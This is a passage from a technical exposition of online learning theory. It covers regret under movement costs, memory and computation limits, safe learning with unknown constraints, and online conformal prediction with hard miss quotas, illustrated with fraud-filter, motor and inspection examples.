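Changing a system can be expensive even when labels arrive at once. Suppose the operator pays λ for each unit of distance that the parameters move. D is again the width of the permitted range, and L the limit on the loss's steepness. Online gradient descent with step size η moves the parameters by at most ηL in a round. Over T rounds, its regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2, and the movement costs at most ληLT. The best step size makes the total

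D√(T(L² + 2λL)).

With D and L equal to 1 and a million rounds, this is 1,000 if there is no penalty on movement and about 14,200 if the penalty λ is 100. The total grows only with the square root of the penalty because the learner compensates by taking smaller steps. Jacobsen and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence on λ, apart from logarithmic factors, for every interval of rounds and for penalties that change over time. They also show that delay acts like a penalty on movement. If d labels are pending, the penalty is at most dL, and the formula above becomes DL√(T(1 + 2d)), which grows with d in the same way as the bound for delayed feedback.

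Operators often limit changes with a schedule instead of a penalty for each change. If the bank updates its weights only once a night, each day counts as one round of a million payments. Over a year, even if every label were available by nightfall, the bound for ten models would be 20.5 days' worth of errors, or 20.5 million. That is a thousand times the bound for updating after every payment. An opponent who changes the pattern of losses each morning can force about 14.7 million errors on average. Updating less often leaves more time to check each new version but weakens the regret bound.

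### Memory

Multiplicative weights stores one running total per model. Ten models need very little memory. But if the bank has 40 optional rules and treats every combination of them as a model, there are 2^40 models, about 1.1 trillion, and their totals would fill about nine terabytes.

In *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein prove that the memory a learner needs depends on whether the adversary can react to its choices. Against an oblivious adversary, a learner with n models needs only polylogarithmic memory (a fixed power of log(nT), where T is the number of rounds) to make its regret per round go to zero. Against an adaptive adversary, √n memory is necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors.

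The low-memory algorithms keep a small pool of models, run multiplicative weights on the pool, and regularly add new models at random. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (Peng and Zhang, 2022) gave the first such algorithm for general loss sequences. It drops a model if an older member of the pool has done almost as well since the newer one joined. The pool may never contain the best model overall. If an older member would have pushed that model out had it joined at a given moment, the pool was already doing almost as well without it. Otherwise, the model would have stayed for good. There can't be many moments when it would have stayed, because at each of them the algorithm has at least a 1 in n chance of drawing the best model and keeping it.

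This argument compares what happened with what would have happened if the learner had drawn a different model. The losses must be the same in both cases, which holds if the adversary fixed them in advance. An adaptive adversary can break this condition by watching which models the learner follows and then giving those models high losses.

Peng and Rubinstein prove a lower bound on the memory a learner needs to do well. Their adversary divides time into epochs of √n/10 rounds and hides about √n good models among the rest. A good model has zero loss until the learner follows it, then a loss of ½ for the rest of the epoch. The other models have an average loss of ½ or more. A learner can therefore do well only by following a different good model in almost every round. It must either remember about √n of them or keep finding new ones, and the proof shows that finding them with much less memory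 would solve a communication problem known to be hard. The learner can follow at most a tenth of the good models in an epoch, so the best of them has an average loss of at most 1/20 per round.

Reducing the regret to a fraction ε of the rounds takes memory of about √n/ε. For the 1.1 trillion combinations, √n is about a million, so ε = 0.01 takes about 100 million numbers, or less than a gigabyte, ignoring logarithmic factors. A still stronger adversary also sees the probabilities with which the learner is about to choose. This could be a fraud ring with a copy of the bank's software and its current state. Peng and Zhang prove that the learner then needs memory of order n to guarantee regret that grows no faster than T^0.99 over long periods, so saving memory is impossible in general.

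Low memory also slows learning, even against an oblivious adversary. With room for S numbers, the best possible regret is about √(nT/S). If S is only polylogarithmic, the bound is useful only after more than n rounds, which would take the bank 3,000 years. With room for a million numbers, the best possible regret over a billion payments is about 0.03 per payment, compared with about 0.0001 with full memory.

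With fewer models, a small memory can even support guarantees over short periods. In *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model*, Braverman, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that sees the results of the model it follows and one other model it chooses. With polylogarithmic memory, it achieves regret of √(nW), up to logarithmic factors, on every window of W rounds against an oblivious adversary. The second observation is essential. Without it, the learner cannot tell that another model has become better unless it tries that model, and its regret on some windows must grow almost in proportion to W, however much memory it has.

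Linear structure can remove the memory problem. If the loss of a combination were the sum of separate losses for its 40 rules, the bank could store 40 totals and compute any combination's total from them. Multiplicative weights would then decide separately whether to switch each rule on. Fraud errors don't add up, because two rules that both block the same genuine payment cause only one error. The bank could instead give each rule an adjustable weight, score each payment by adding the weights of the rules it triggers, and measure that score with a convex loss. Online gradient descent would need to store only the 40 current weights, but its regret bound would apply to the convex loss and not to the number of errors.

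### Computation

Multiplicative weights would also have to update 1.1 trillion totals after each payment, and payments arrive every 86 milliseconds on average. Model-fitting software can often find the best combination without examining them all, so it might offer the bank a shortcut. Hazan and Koren study how much such software can help. They assume an optimisation oracle, an idealised procedure that takes any weighted list of past cases and, in a single step, returns the model with the lowest loss on them.

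With the oracle, a learner with N models needs a total time of about log N if the data are random. Hazan and Koren prove that, against an adversary, it needs a total time of order √N to guarantee a regret below ½ per round. Without the oracle, the total time is of order N. For the 40 rules, these times are about 40, a million and a trillion steps, ignoring constants and the effect of how small the regret must be.

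The lower bound comes from a search problem written as a game. The learner has to find the lowest of N points, and each call to the oracle reveals little more than a lower point next to the ones it already knows. On random data, past cases resemble future ones, so the best model for the past is a good choice for the future, but an adversary can choose the data so that this model does poorly.

Hazan and Koren also give an algorithm that matches the √N limit, apart from logarithmic factors. It needs very little computation per round but many more rounds to learn than multiplicative weights. With the 40 rules, it would need about 10 billion payments, or 29 years, to reduce regret to 0.01 per payment. Multiplicative weights would need only about 139,000 payments, or a few hours, but would make more than a trillion updates for each payment.

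This barrier also disappears when the losses are linear or convex, and the total time falls to a power of log N in many cases. General losses on continuous parameters are harder than the finite case, because Hazan and Koren show that the time can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, even with a perfect optimiser. An engineer who could always find the best neural network for past data would therefore still not have an efficient online learner with a worst-case guarantee.

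Even when a class of models has small Littlestone dimension, a learner that doesn't know the class's structure can make far more mistakes than one that does. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) studies the case where some model in the class is always right, but the learner can access the class only through an optimisation oracle, which returns a model that best fits the examples it is given. For some classes of Littlestone dimension 19, such a learner makes on the order of 2^19 (about 524,000) mistakes, while one that knows the class makes at most 19. This happens because several models often fit the past data equally well, and an adversary can make the oracle return the least informative one.

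Limiting the number of oracle calls can also increase regret. In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) prove that a learner limited to Q calls, where Q is much smaller than √T, has regret of at least order T/Q, even for some classes of Littlestone dimension 1. If the bank could access its models only through one oracle call each night, it would make 365 calls a year over 365 million payments, so its worst-case regret would be at least on the order of a million errors. It is still unclear how many calls are enough. The paper's algorithm has regret that grows with T at close to the best possible rate, but it may need about T² calls for a class of VC dimension 1.

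Restricting the adversary helps here, as it did with infinite Littlestone dimension. In the smoothed model, where a smaller σ gives the adversary more freedom, a learner can be efficient, but its regret must then be higher. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose running time is well below √(d/σ), where d is now the VC dimension, has regret at least on the order of √(T√(d/σ)). If d is 1 and σ is one in a million, this lower bound is eight or nine times the regret possible with unlimited computation, ignoring constants.

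The model caps the density of the inputs relative to a reference distribution, and most earlier efficient algorithms required the operator to know that distribution. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Before each prediction, the learner adds fresh random noise to the losses on its past data and calls the oracle to find the best model. The noise keeps a single new label from drastically changing which model is chosen. The regret is at most about d√(T/σ), apart from logarithmic factors, and the method requires knowing neither σ nor T. With d = 1 and σ = 0.01, that is about 0.0003 per payment over a billion payments if labels arrive immediately. However, the method makes one oracle call per payment, so the bank would have to refit its filter to its entire history every 86 milliseconds. The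 theory counts each refit as a single step.

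## Safety on every round while still learning

Regret bounds cannot enforce a hard constraint. Some hard constraints need only a fixed check, such as checking each card against the bank's list of stolen cards. Constraints are harder to enforce when nobody knows the limit in advance and the system has to find it by acting.

Suppose a learning system sets a motor's power in each round. The load on the bearings is θa, where a is the power setting, between 0 and 1, and θ is a fixed but unknown number between 1 and 2 that depends on what the motor drives. The load must never exceed 1. More power means more output, so the best setting is the highest safe one, 1/θ. After each round, a sensor measures the load with some random error.

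If only the average load mattered, the system could overload the motor for a while and make up for it later. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the constraint value, the amount by which the system exceeds its limit, alternates between −1 and +1. After an even number of rounds T, the total is zero, so the system satisfies a long-term constraint exactly even though it broke the limit on T/2 rounds. Aggarwal also studies an intermediate measure, the largest total excess over any unbroken stretch of rounds, which is 1 in this example. That measure suits an energy budget with a battery behind it, because it equals the reserve the battery needs, but it doesn't suit a bearing that a single overload can crack.

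### A safe place to start

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2025) treats the problem in a general form. In each round, the learner observes the current circumstances, chooses an action, incurs a loss and receives a noisy reading of the constraint function at that action. The function is unknown, except that it belongs to a given class, such as the linear functions. Regret is measured against the best fixed policy that would have been safe on every round.

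The learner has to act in the first round, before it has any readings. If every action is unsafe under some function in the class, any choice breaks the constraint in at least one case the guarantee has to cover. Sridharan and Yoo therefore give the learner an initial safe set, whose actions are safe under every function possible at the start. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, assume a known safe starting point for the same reason.

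Prior knowledge about the system can supply this set. Because θ is at most 2, every motor setting up to 0.5 is safe. *Safety by Design* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a broader class of problems, where the zero action is always safe and known bounds on the unknown quantities extend the safe set to an interval. Without an upper limit on θ, the engineer could be certain only that a setting of 0 is safe.

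For a classifier, the safe action can be to order a test instead of making a prediction. SCOUT, an algorithm from *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025), orders a test whenever a baseline policy that knows the true parameters would order one. Its regret still grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

### Optimistic and pessimistic sets

The algorithm of Sridharan and Yoo repeats these steps:

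1. Keep every constraint function in the class that fits the readings so far, with an allowance for noise.
2. Form an optimistic set, which contains every action that at least one remaining function permits, and a pessimistic set, which contains only the actions that all of them permit.
3. Let an ordinary online learner choose an action from the optimistic set.
4. Map that choice to an action in the pessimistic set, and carry it out.
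5. Pass the loss to the online learner, and use the new reading to narrow down the functions.

With high probability, the true function is always among the functions that remain, so every action the system carries out is safe. The optimistic set also contains the best safe action, so the online learner can compete with that action. This answers the second premise of the incompatibility argument, that uncontrolled data change the function. Data can still change which action the system takes, but only among actions already shown to be safe.

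For the motor, the pessimistic set initially runs from 0 to 0.5 and the optimistic set from 0 to 1. Once the readings narrow θ to between 1.1 and 1.3, settings up to 0.77 are provably safe and those up to 0.91 are possibly safe. The online learner picks 0.91, because more power means more output, and the mapping reduces it to 0.77. If θ is 1.2, the best safe setting is 0.83, so caution keeps the motor 0.06 below it in that round.

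If the sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.1, one reading at a setting of 0.5 gives an estimate of θ with a standard deviation of 0.2. Sixteen readings reduce that to 0.05, so the interval from 1.1 to 1.3 extends two standard deviations on each side of 1.2. That margin is too small for a guarantee over a million rounds. With about 144 readings, the same interval would extend six standard deviations on each side, and the chance of underestimating θ in at least one round would be about 0.1%.

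The mapping scales the setting down so that the load is at most 1 for every remaining value of θ. At a setting of 0.91, those values put the load between 1.00 and 1.18, so the mapping divides the setting by 1.18. The reduction is larger when the load at the chosen setting is more uncertain, which is also when the next reading is especially useful.

Sridharan and Yoo turn this into a measure of difficulty. For each round, they take the loss that the mapping adds and subtract κ times the uncertainty about the constraint at the action carried out. The number κ sets how much added loss the measure allows in exchange for information. If some fixed κ keeps the measure at or below zero, the total added loss is at most κ times the total uncertainty at the actions carried out. That total grows slowly because each reading reduces the remaining uncertainty.

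### The cost of caution

After t rounds, the uncertainty about θ is proportional to 1/√t, and so is the motor's lost output per round. The total loss over T rounds is therefore of order √T. With the margin of six standard deviations and a true θ of 1.2, the total loss is about 1,000 over a million rounds. The best safe setting would produce about 833,000 in that time, so caution reduces output by about 0.12%.

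Earlier methods for unknown linear constraints had regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, as Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*. These methods used an initial block of rounds only to measure the constraint. A block of m rounds adds regret proportional to m and leaves an error of about 1/√m in each later round, so the total regret is about m + T/√m, which is smallest when m is of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

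Hutchinson and colleagues remove the separate measuring phase by choosing an action optimistically and then scaling it down. Sridharan and Yoo obtained the same rate at about the same time. When there are several settings to choose at once, scaling keeps the direction of the online learner's choice, so the readings give more information about the constraint in that direction than if the learner moved to the nearest safe action.

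For linear losses and constraints, Sridharan and Yoo's bound is of order (d/b)√T, up to a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of settings and b is the radius of the initial safe set, so halving that radius doubles the bound.

The proved constants are much worse than the estimate for the motor suggests. In the theorem of Hutchinson and colleagues, the term for the loss due to safety is about 228,000 over a million rounds when the chance of failure is at most 2%. A motor that stayed at 0.5 and learned nothing would lose about 333,000 over the same period. Over a hundred million rounds, the safety term falls from 0.23 to 0.03 per round, so the guarantee is useful only over long runs.

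The original algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues can also take too long to run, because it has to search a set of actions that may not be convex. Their faster version needs only 2d projections (finding the nearest point in a convex set) per round, where d is the number of settings, but its regret bound is higher by a factor of about √d. With ten settings, that means 20 projections per round and a regret bound roughly three times as high.

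If the constraint has to hold only in total, the learner can skip the mapping and carry out the optimistic choice. Sridharan and Yoo show that the total violation then grows like √T for linear constraints, apart from logarithmic factors, and that their measure of difficulty disappears from both bounds. The motor would start at full power, with a load of 1.2. In simple simulations by Hutchinson and colleagues, a method designed for long-term constraints had the lowest regret but violated the constraint substantially. Their own algorithm had somewhat higher regret and never violated a fixed constraint.

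### When safe learning stalls

The motor can reach its best setting because every safe reading gives information about θ, which determines the load at every other setting. Sridharan and Yoo give an example where safe readings give no such information. The constraint is linear with an unknown direction, and the only action in the initial safe set is zero. That action's constraint value is zero under every function in the class, so its readings contain only noise, and the learner can never rule out any function or prove a second action safe.

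Even informative readings may not be enough to prove that the best setting is safe. Suppose a fan's vibration must not exceed 10 units, and the engineer knows that it changes by at most 0.02 units for each extra revolution per minute (rpm). At 1,000 rpm the vibration is 4, which proves that every speed up to 1,300 rpm is safe. At 1,300 rpm it is 8, which proves the same up to 1,400 rpm. At 1,400 rpm it reaches exactly 10, because the fan is close to a resonance. No reading at or below 1,400 rpm can show that 1,800 rpm is safe, even if that would be the best speed, the vibration falls again above 1,600 rpm, and the fan could pass through the resonance too quickly for vibration to build up.

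Sridharan and Yoo prove that regret must grow in proportion to T in such cases. Suppose a learner that knows the constraint perfectly on a set of safe actions still cannot prove any other action safe, and every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least c. Then any learner that starts in that set and stays safe has regret of at least cT. For the fan, a disadvantage of 0.2 per round adds up to 200,000 over a million rounds. They also show that, in a setting with fixed losses, no safe learner can make its regret per round vanish if the average of their difficulty measure over time stays above zero. This result is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how soon learning stalls.

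Because of this limit, safe Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a machine's best setting using a statistical model of its behaviour, aims only for the best setting within a reachable safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest such set by starting from a safe seed and repeatedly adding whatever the algorithm could prove safe from there. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which concerns robots, uses a limit on how fast the constraint can change, as in the fan example, and proves that its result is close to the best within the reachable set. *GoSafe* (2021) gives a similar guarantee and reaches the global optimum only if that optimum lies in the reachable set. "Optimal" in these theorems therefore refers to the best reachable setting, which for the fan could be much worse than the best safe setting.

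The choice of seed set therefore matters. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids the problem by making stronger assumptions about the seed set. For linear constraints, the set needs to grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. With a finite list of actions, Sridharan and Yoo require that some safe action can distinguish between the remaining constraint functions whenever the learner still doesn't know which actions are safe.

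Taking a measurement can also use up the safety margin. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, considers a device with a fixed thermal reserve. A command of size u earns a reward of u and uses up θu² of the reserve, and the sensor reports θu plus noise. A healthy device has θ = 0 and could run at full power forever, while a worn one has a positive θ. The controller is not given θ, and the commands that would reveal whether the device is worn also drain the reserve if it is.

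Suppose θ is 1 in the worn device, the reserve is 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the largest command is 1. By Saligrama's formula, the controller can collect at most 1 nat of evidence (the natural-logarithm unit of information) before it exceeds what a worn device could withstand. To rule out a worn device with an error probability of 1/T² over T rounds, it needs about 2 ln T nats, or 28 for a million rounds. More rounds don't help, because the required evidence grows while the available evidence stays the same. On a healthy device, every controller that would be safe on a worn one loses at least about 184,000 of the million units it could have earned.

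Saligrama also shows that learning can succeed if the controller can repeat a safe and informative experiment any number of times. Its regret can then be as low as order √(T log T). In the paper's braking example, braking as hard as possible is both the safest and the most informative action.

### A bounded number of failures

In a machine with momentum or temperature, an action also affects later rounds, and a controller based on a wrong model of the machine may let its state drift far out of range. Engineers often start from a controller known to keep the machine stable. Yu (2025), in *Safe and Scalable Learning-based Control*, says it is often unrealistic to assume that such a controller is available, because stabilising a system can be hard even when its dynamics are known.

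Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, assume that the true dynamics lie in a known set of models, which may be large, and count a mistake whenever the system fails its requirements. At each step, their method picks a model that fits all the observations so far and applies a controller designed for that model. The controller must tolerate a small error ρ in the model's parameters.

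A controller designed for the chosen model should work as long as that model explains everything observed, even if it isn't the true one. If the system keeps failing, the observations eventually contradict the model, and the method has to choose another. Ho and colleagues call this "chasing" consistent models, and they bound the total distance the chosen model can move. When the consistent parameters always form a convex set, the method can pick the Steiner point, a kind of centre. With n parameters, the total movement is then at most n/2 times the diameter of the original set.

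The number of mistakes over the system's whole life is at most

M(2γD/ρ + 1),

where M is the most mistakes the controller could make if it always knew the parameters to within ρ, D is the diameter of the original set of parameters, and γ is n/2 for the Steiner point. With two parameters, M = 5, D = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 205 mistakes. If the consistent parameters don't form a convex set, the available bound can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

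A second theorem limits how far the state can ever move from its target, even while the controller is making mistakes. It requires that an error in the parameters can enlarge the state by only a limited factor in one step. With the two-parameter example and both constants in that condition set to 1, the long-run limit is about 12. If the diameter of the parameter set were 10 instead of 2, the limit would be about 35,000, because it grows exponentially with the diameter. A real machine would break long before its state reached that limit, so the guarantee is useful only when the initial uncertainty is moderate.

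These bounds allow some failures, so they don't enforce a hard constraint. The failures can happen at any time, so a machine could run well for years and then fail when new conditions expose an error in the model. But the method needs no initial safe set, and its guarantee is not probabilistic, because it covers every disturbance up to a stated size.

The method did much better in simulation than these bounds suggest. Ho and colleagues tested it on swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, with 900 adversarially chosen combinations of parameters, noise and disturbances. It did only slightly worse than the best controller that knew the true model. In a thesis, Yu applies related methods to voltage control in a power network whose layout the controller doesn't know. Yu proves that voltages return to safe limits in finite time and tests the approach on a model of a 56-node network in Southern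 California.

A learner controlling a linear system with quadratic costs can satisfy constraints throughout learning and still have regret of order √T, as *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) proves.

### If the constraint has the wrong form

All these guarantees depend on the true constraint belonging to the assumed class. Suppose the load on the motor is a + 0.4a², but the algorithm models it as θa. At a setting of 0.5 the true load is 0.6, so many readings there would put the estimate of θ close to 1.2. The algorithm would then certify settings up to about 0.83, where the true load is 1.11, above the limit of 1. More readings at 0.5 would only narrow the estimate around the wrong value.

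A larger class reduces this risk but makes the algorithm more cautious, because an action must be safe under more functions before it counts as safe. Sridharan and Yoo's general theorem allows rich classes, including neural networks, but it assumes that suitable learning procedures exist. Their concrete algorithm with √T regret covers only linear losses and constraints.

### If the constraint changes

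The algorithm also assumes a fixed constraint. Suppose the motor's readings have narrowed the estimate of θ to between 1.19 and 1.21, and wear then raises θ to 1.3. The algorithm still certifies a setting of 0.826, which now produces a load of 1.07. Old readings outweigh the new ones, so the error can persist.

Hamoud and colleagues prove that a system can avoid every violation of a changing constraint if the constraint changes by at most δ between rounds. Their simplest method tightens the previous round's constraint by δ and, among the actions that meet it, picks the one that would have had the lowest loss in the previous round. For the motor, if the load at any setting can change by at most 0.01 between rounds, the method picks a setting whose load would have been at most 0.99 in the previous round. If the losses don't change, the regret over T rounds against the best safe action in each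 round is at most of order T√δ. Ignoring constants, that is an average of 0.1 per round when δ is 0.01 and 0.01 per round when δ is 0.0001.

The method needs the whole constraint function, without noise, after every round, and in every round some action must be safe by a fixed margin. Delay makes safety much harder to guarantee when the constraint changes. If the load function arrives 99 rounds late, it may have changed by 0.01 a hundred times, so the margin needed to cover those changes takes up the entire limit and the motor has to stop. If the constraint is fixed, late readings only delay the expansion of the safe set.

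No algorithm can give this kind of guarantee when readings are noisy and the limit can change without restriction. Aggarwal compares two cases in which the learner gains by choosing a higher action. In one, the limit is always 0.5 and each reading has an error of plus or minus 0.3. In the other, the readings are exact but the limit jumps at random between 0.2 and 0.8. The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Staying well below 0.5 causes regret in the first case, while going higher causes violations in the second. Aggarwal proves that either the expected regret in the first case or the expected total violation in the second must average at least 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. If exceeding the limit in one round can be offset in others, Aggarwal's own algorithm keeps both the regret and the largest total excess close to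 order √T over T rounds.

### Safe with high probability

Sridharan and Yoo's theorem guarantees that the probability that every action in the run is safe is at least 1−3δ, where δ is here a failure probability that the operator chooses. The operator can make δ very small without widening the safety margin much. In the bound of Hutchinson and colleagues, over a million rounds, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million widens the part of the margin that allows for noise by only about a third. However, this calculation relies on a known limit on how often large sensor errors occur, and if that limit is wrong, the real chance of failure may be much higher. The theorem also doesn't restrict how many violations follow a failure.

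The guarantee covers the load without noise, so it matters whether the noise comes from the sensor or from the load itself. If the load fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1, a setting with an average load of 0.99 passes the test but exceeds the limit in about 46% of rounds. *Safety by Design* instead applies the limit to the value that actually occurs in each round, which requires an extra margin for the fluctuations. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, the motor's average load would have to stay at or below about 0.52 to keep the chance of an overload to one in a million per round.

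## Controlled error rates when the data drift

A system can make fewer errors by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction methods adjust the size of this set so that the true answer falls outside it at a chosen rate. A round on which this happens is called a miscoverage, or miss.

Suppose a factory's inspection system lists the faults that each rejected part may have, and a technician prepares tools for every fault on the list. A longer list takes more preparation, but a list that omits the actual fault leaves the technician with the wrong tools. The bank's fraud filter has only two labels, so its set can contain "fraud", "genuine", both or neither. A set with both labels rules nothing out, so the bank would have to send that payment to an investigator.

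The basic method uses a score for how badly each possible answer fits the input, such as one minus the model's probability for that answer. Suppose the factory has the scores of the true faults for 999 past parts. It takes the 900th smallest as a cut-off and lists every fault whose score for the new part is no higher than that. If the parts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the score of the new part's true fault is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The list omits the true fault only if that score takes one of the top 100 ranks, so the probability of an omission is 10%. This holds for any model, although a poor model produces longer lists.

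### Adjusting the error level

Drift breaks this symmetry. If a new supplier's parts fail in unfamiliar ways, their true faults will score higher than before, and the old cut-off might miss 30% of them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore let the system adjust a working error level α_t after every round:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target rate, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size the operator chooses. The system sets its cut-off so that a fraction α_t of the past scores lie above it. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

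The level never drops below −γ(1−α) or rises above 1 + γα. When it is at or below 0, the system gives the full set, which contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the level rises. When it is at or above 1, the system gives the empty set, which always misses, so the level falls.

Let M_T be the number of misses in T rounds. If the level starts at α, adding up all the updates gives α_{T+1} = α + γ(αT − M_T), and therefore

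M_T/T − α = (α − α_{T+1})/(γT).

For T = 10,000, the numerator is at most 0.9005 in absolute value and the denominator is 50, so the observed miss rate is within 1.8 percentage points of the 10% target. The system can have at most 20 more misses than the target of 1,000, but up to 180 fewer.

This derivation doesn't rely on probability or any assumption about the data, so the bound holds even against an opponent who sees each prediction set before choosing the true answer. Like a regret bound, it is a guarantee about the update rule, so it holds however the model changes between rounds.

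The bound is much weaker over short periods. After a long run of easy parts, the level can be close to 1, and a sudden change can cause up to 223 misses in a row before the system gives a full set. A step size of 0.05 would reduce that to 23, but each miss would move the level by 0.045 and the set sizes would swing widely.

### Meeting the target without predicting anything

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) describes a method that alternates between full and empty prediction sets without using the inputs. For a target miss rate of 10%, it gives nine sets containing every possible label, then an empty one, and repeats. Its miss rate is exactly 10% after every tenth round, whatever data arrive. A technician who received these sets as lists of possible faults would prepare for every fault nine times out of ten and for none the tenth time.

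A guaranteed miss rate is therefore useful only with a measure of set size. The alternating method's sets contain 90% of all possible answers on average. Liu shows that no method can do better if every outcome is equally likely and the inputs carry no information. With a useful model, the sets should be much smaller.

Like the bank's overall error rate, an overall miss rate doesn't show which cases are missed. A system with a 10% miss rate could still miss every fraud.

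### A quota that holds at every round

Controlling the long-run miss rate is not enough if each miss uses up a scarce resource. In Liu's version of the inspection example, every miss needs an immediate correction, and the factory gains the resources for one correction before each of parts 10, 20, 30 and so on. It can save unused corrections but cannot borrow future ones. After t parts, the number of misses must therefore be at most 0.1t, rounded down. This hard constraint applies to a running count, whereas those on a motor's load applied to each action separately. With the step size above, the method of Gibbs and Candès can exceed this quota by up to 21 misses.

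The quota is zero for the first nine parts, and it has to hold for every sequence of data. Any fault left off a list could be the true one, so the first nine lists must include every possible fault.

A simple guard can keep any method within its quota of misses, provided that each label arrives before the next round. The guard replaces the proposed set with the full set whenever another miss would exceed the quota. This works under any drift, but the sets may become useless. If every proposed set missed, the guard would give nine full sets for every proposed set it let through, much like the alternating method.

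Liu asks how much extra set size the quota makes unavoidable. To separate this from the difficulty of learning, the analysis assumes i.i.d. data from a known distribution. It compares a method's total set size with that of the best unconstrained method, which misses with probability α on every round. The smallest possible extra size depends on when the operator measures it:

| When the operator measures the extra size | Order of growth | Value for a million rounds, ignoring constants |
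|---|---|---|
| At an end date known in advance, on average over runs | log T | 14 |
| At the fixed time when the average over runs is largest | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| At each run's own worst time, found in hindsight, then averaged | √T | 1,000 |

No method can improve on these orders, even if it knows both T and the distribution. Allowing a fixed number of extra misses, as Gibbs and Candès's method does, doesn't lower the T^(1/3) rate.

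### Where the extra size comes from

Liu's proof splits the expected extra size after T rounds into three parts:

λ × E[unused quota] + E[Σ ψ(p_t)] + E[Σ ε_t].

The unused quota is αT − M_T, and λ is the rate at which the smallest possible set size grows as the permitted miss rate falls. In the second part, p_t is the chance of a miss in round t, and ψ(p_t) is the penalty for letting p_t differ from α. The penalty arises because the smallest possible set size is usually a convex function of the miss rate, so switching between cautious and risky sets gives a larger total size than keeping the rate steady. The third part, ε_t, is any size beyond the smallest possible for that p_t.

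In Liu's main example, the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, and the best set with miss rate q is an interval of length 1 − 1.25q + 0.25q². For a 10% miss rate, the length is 0.8775, each unused miss adds 1.2 to the total length, and ψ(p) is (p − 0.1)²/4.

A method that kept p_t at exactly 0.1 would incur no penalty, but its number of misses would vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 300 over a million rounds. Its probability of never exceeding the quota would be at most of order 1/√T. To stay within the quota, a method must therefore keep some of it in reserve and adjust p_t in response to past misses.

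Suppose the algorithm keeps the reserve between 0 and L. The reserve then adds at most λL to the total size. Keeping the count of misses inside that band requires changes in p_t that add about 1/L² per round, or T/L² in total. A larger L increases the first term and decreases the second, and the two balance when L is of order T^(1/3).

Liu's Barrier rule works this way without needing T. It limits the reserve to 4 + t^(1/3), with the cube root rounded up. After 1,000 rounds, the quota is 100 misses. If 97 have occurred, Barrier targets a miss probability of 7.5% in the next round, and if 88 have, it targets 12.1%. It can compute its cut-offs from past scores, so it doesn't require their distribution.

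If the operator announces the end date, the system can use up its reserve by then, which leaves an extra size of only order log T. Liu's Counting rule is based on all sequences of hits and misses that stay within the quota and use it up exactly at the end. It sets the miss probability to the fraction of the remaining sequences in which the next round is a miss. However, any method whose final extra size is of order log T must have an average extra size of at least order √(T/log T) at some earlier time.

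The √T rate comes from chance variation between runs. In an unlucky run, the best unconstrained sets would miss several hundred more times than allowed, and the system must give larger sets to prevent the excess. Lucky and unlucky runs balance out when averaged at a fixed time, but not when the operator picks each run's worst moment.

### The price in experiments

Liu simulated the interval example for up to 262,144 rounds with a 10% target. The largest average extra length was 43.9 for Barrier and about 160 for the simple guard applied to the best fixed cut-off. The best unconstrained intervals have a total length of about 230,000, so even the guard added less than 0.1%. When Liu measured each run at its own worst time, the guard did slightly better, with an extra length of about 160 compared with 175 for Barrier.

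The best order of growth doesn't guarantee the best result over a realistic number of rounds. Over 16,380 rounds, a method that knows the distribution and the end date can reduce its largest average extra length to about 5.7 at best. Barrier's was 18.9, mostly because of unused quota. The method of Gibbs and Candès, with the guard and a step size tuned for that number of rounds, reached 10.2.

Liu also used California house prices, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and split the 20,640 observations into training, validation and test data in five ways. For each split, two models, ridge regression and a collection of decision trees called Extra Trees, predicted prices for 5,160 test houses in 32 random orders. Without a guard, the method of Gibbs and Candès ended with a miss rate of 10.00% but exceeded the running quota in every run, by as many as 12 misses.

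The guard removed every violation and lengthened the average interval by 2.9% for ridge regression (from 0.354 to 0.364) and 4.1% for Extra Trees (from 0.280 to 0.291). Barrier also had no violations, and its intervals were shorter than the guarded ones by 1.3% for ridge regression and 1.8% for Extra Trees. Barrier gave a full set on about 0.5% of rounds, compared with 1.7% for the guard.

These are modest penalties for a hard constraint, but shuffling the houses removed any drift. The quota still holds under drift, but Liu's limits on set size need a stable distribution. An extension covers a stream with N stable periods if the operator knows in advance when each period starts and restarts Barrier at those times. The extra size is then at most of order N^(2/3) × T^(1/3).

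### Late labels

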